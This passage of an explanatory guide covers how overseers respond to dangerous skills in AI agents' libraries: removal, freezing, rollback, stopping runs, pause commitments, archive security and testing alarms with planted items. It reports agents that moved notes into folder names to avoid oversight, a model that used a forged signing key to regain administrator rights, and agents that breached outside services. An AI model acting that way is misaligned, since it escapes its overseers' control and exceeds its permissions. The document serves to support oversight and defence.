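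Removing an item doesn't remove the ability. The agent may have copies under other names, or it may write the skill again. After discovering the break-in on 5 July, OpenAI rebuilt the package store and removed the shared login that the agents had used to leave notes. Within three days, the agents were writing messages in folder names, which needed no login. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when the first message board was in use, and it thinks the training reinforced the habit of improvising such channels.

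Freezing additions lets the agent keep working but stops it from saving anything new to the library, which gives readers time to catch up. The agent can still combine the skills it already has, or keep notes somewhere else, as the folder names show. If the model is still training, it can also keep improving while the library stays the same.

In a rollback, the overseer restores a snapshot taken before the first sign. The agent loses any useful work it has done since then, and the overseer has to know when the first sign really appeared. A rollback also doesn't change anything outside the snapshot. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model found a signing key and forging code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to make itself an administrator again.

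Finally, she can stop the run. This is the only response that halts everything, but it is also the most expensive, so people will be reluctant to use it in response to an alarm that is right 30% of the time. Stopping the run can also take longer than expected if nobody knows where every copy is running. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the model family behind the attack by 23 July, then found one more version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

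The overseer should set the conditions for restarting when it sets the response. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, two days after finding the break-in, and agents were back on the internet the next day. It was more careful with another model, according to its post about models that work for long periods. OpenAI paused access to that internal model after unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. It then wrote new tests based on the behaviour and strengthened the model and its safeguards before restoring access under monitoring.

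### What developers have committed to

Developers' published rules for pausing depend on a model's measured capabilities or its behaviour. Once a model under development reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework also committed the company to pausing development at that point.

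OpenAI paused parts of its development in August 2026, after preliminary evidence that its model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber attacks. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until it had more evidence that its safeguards worked. Fortune reports that OpenAI had never paused parts of its development over safety concerns until then.

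The 30-minute rule is the more specific commitment. It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and release. The Japanese report on it says that training now takes place without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

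*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes another proposal, which would apply to several companies. OpenAI wants developers to show at each agreed threshold that their safeguards are adequate before they go further. It suggests that the first check should cover how well people can monitor a model, but it does not set the threshold.

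Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest preparing protective measures in advance, based on forecasts of when a model will reach one of the company's capability thresholds.

None of these commitments appears to name a skill library, an archive or a lineage as a trigger. The closest is in OpenAI's incident response plan, which lists unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs as a reason to escalate, and would have covered the message board. OpenAI's monitors also examine an agent's tool actions, which normally include saving a skill. But they check whether an action breaks a rule, whereas an overseer reading a library also wants to know what the new skill makes possible. For now, she would have to write a trigger based on that into her own organisation's rules.

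### The archive as a hazard

Each snapshot an overseer keeps could be stolen. When Wang and colleagues gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT, AutoGPT succeeded at Minecraft tasks it had always failed before. A thief could likewise give a stolen library of attack tools to another agent. A library is usually a small collection of text files, so it is far easier to copy than a large model's weights.

Good record-keeping makes this worse. If she takes weekly snapshots, a dangerous skill that stays in the library for a year will be copied 52 times. Her quarantine folder collects the items she fears most, and the second grid suggested earlier collects the riskiest script in every cell. She should encrypt these stores, keep them separate from ordinary backups and log everyone who opens them. If a skill exploits an unknown flaw in someone's software, she should also tell the people who can fix it, as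 OpenAI told Artifactory's developer on 6 July. A stolen copy of the skill is much less useful once users have installed the fix.

Keeping the record secret conflicts with letting outsiders audit it. An organisation that reads its own record has reasons to interpret it generously, so outsiders should be able to check its interpretation. But every outsider with a copy could leak it, and publishing the alarming items would make them available to everyone.

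The July investigation used a workable compromise. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. It could remove non-public information from their report, but the report states whether any removals mattered to its conclusions. The arrangement depended on OpenAI's consent and did not cover the earlier incidents or the company's own response.

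For regular audits, the overseer could let outsiders run tests on the archive without taking copies. Shah and colleagues recommend something similar for a model's weights, with staff working through secure interfaces so that few people have direct access. The overseer could also publish the number of alarms, how long each took to resolve and a hash of every snapshot. Publishing these would not reveal any skills, and auditors could later use the hashes to confirm that nobody had altered the snapshots they were shown.

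### Planting items to test the alarm

The most direct way to test an alarm is to plant known items and see who notices. For example, an overseer could write a skill, in the style of the agent's own, that gets into a test machine through a weakness she has built into it. She would add it only to the copy of the record that readers see, not to the live library, so that the agent can't learn from it. Then she would measure whether anyone flags it, and how long the reading and the decision take.

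Suppose she plants 20 items over several months and readers flag 18. The observed detection rate is 90%, but with so few items the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. To be 95% confident that the alarm misses fewer than 5% of such items, she would have to plant 59, and readers would have to catch every one.

The delays matter as much. If her lead time is 48 hours and only 12 of the 18 led to a decision early enough to stop the agent within that time, the alarm worked 60% of the time. She should check whether the slowest cases have something in common, such as arriving on a Friday evening.

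Each type of alarm needs its own kind of planted test. To test a trend alarm, a tester can add a series of tasks that move gradually towards a forbidden subject over several weeks. To test the checks on combinations, she can plant two skills, a month apart, that are harmless separately but leak a file when combined. These tests cover only dangers she has thought of, so a high score is only weak evidence that the alarms would catch unexpected ones.

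She could also test the alarm on records from a past incident. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about the next incident because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after studying this one. The company is also adding tripwires based on deception and automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work.

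Readers who know that some items are planted may dismiss a real alarm as a drill. To prevent this, the overseer can keep the list of planted items sealed until the readers have committed to a response, then open it just before they act. This keeps drills from constantly interrupting the agent's ordinary work, but it leaves the final step of carrying out the response untested. The overseer should therefore order a real stop without warning a few times a year and time how long every copy of the agent takes to halt.
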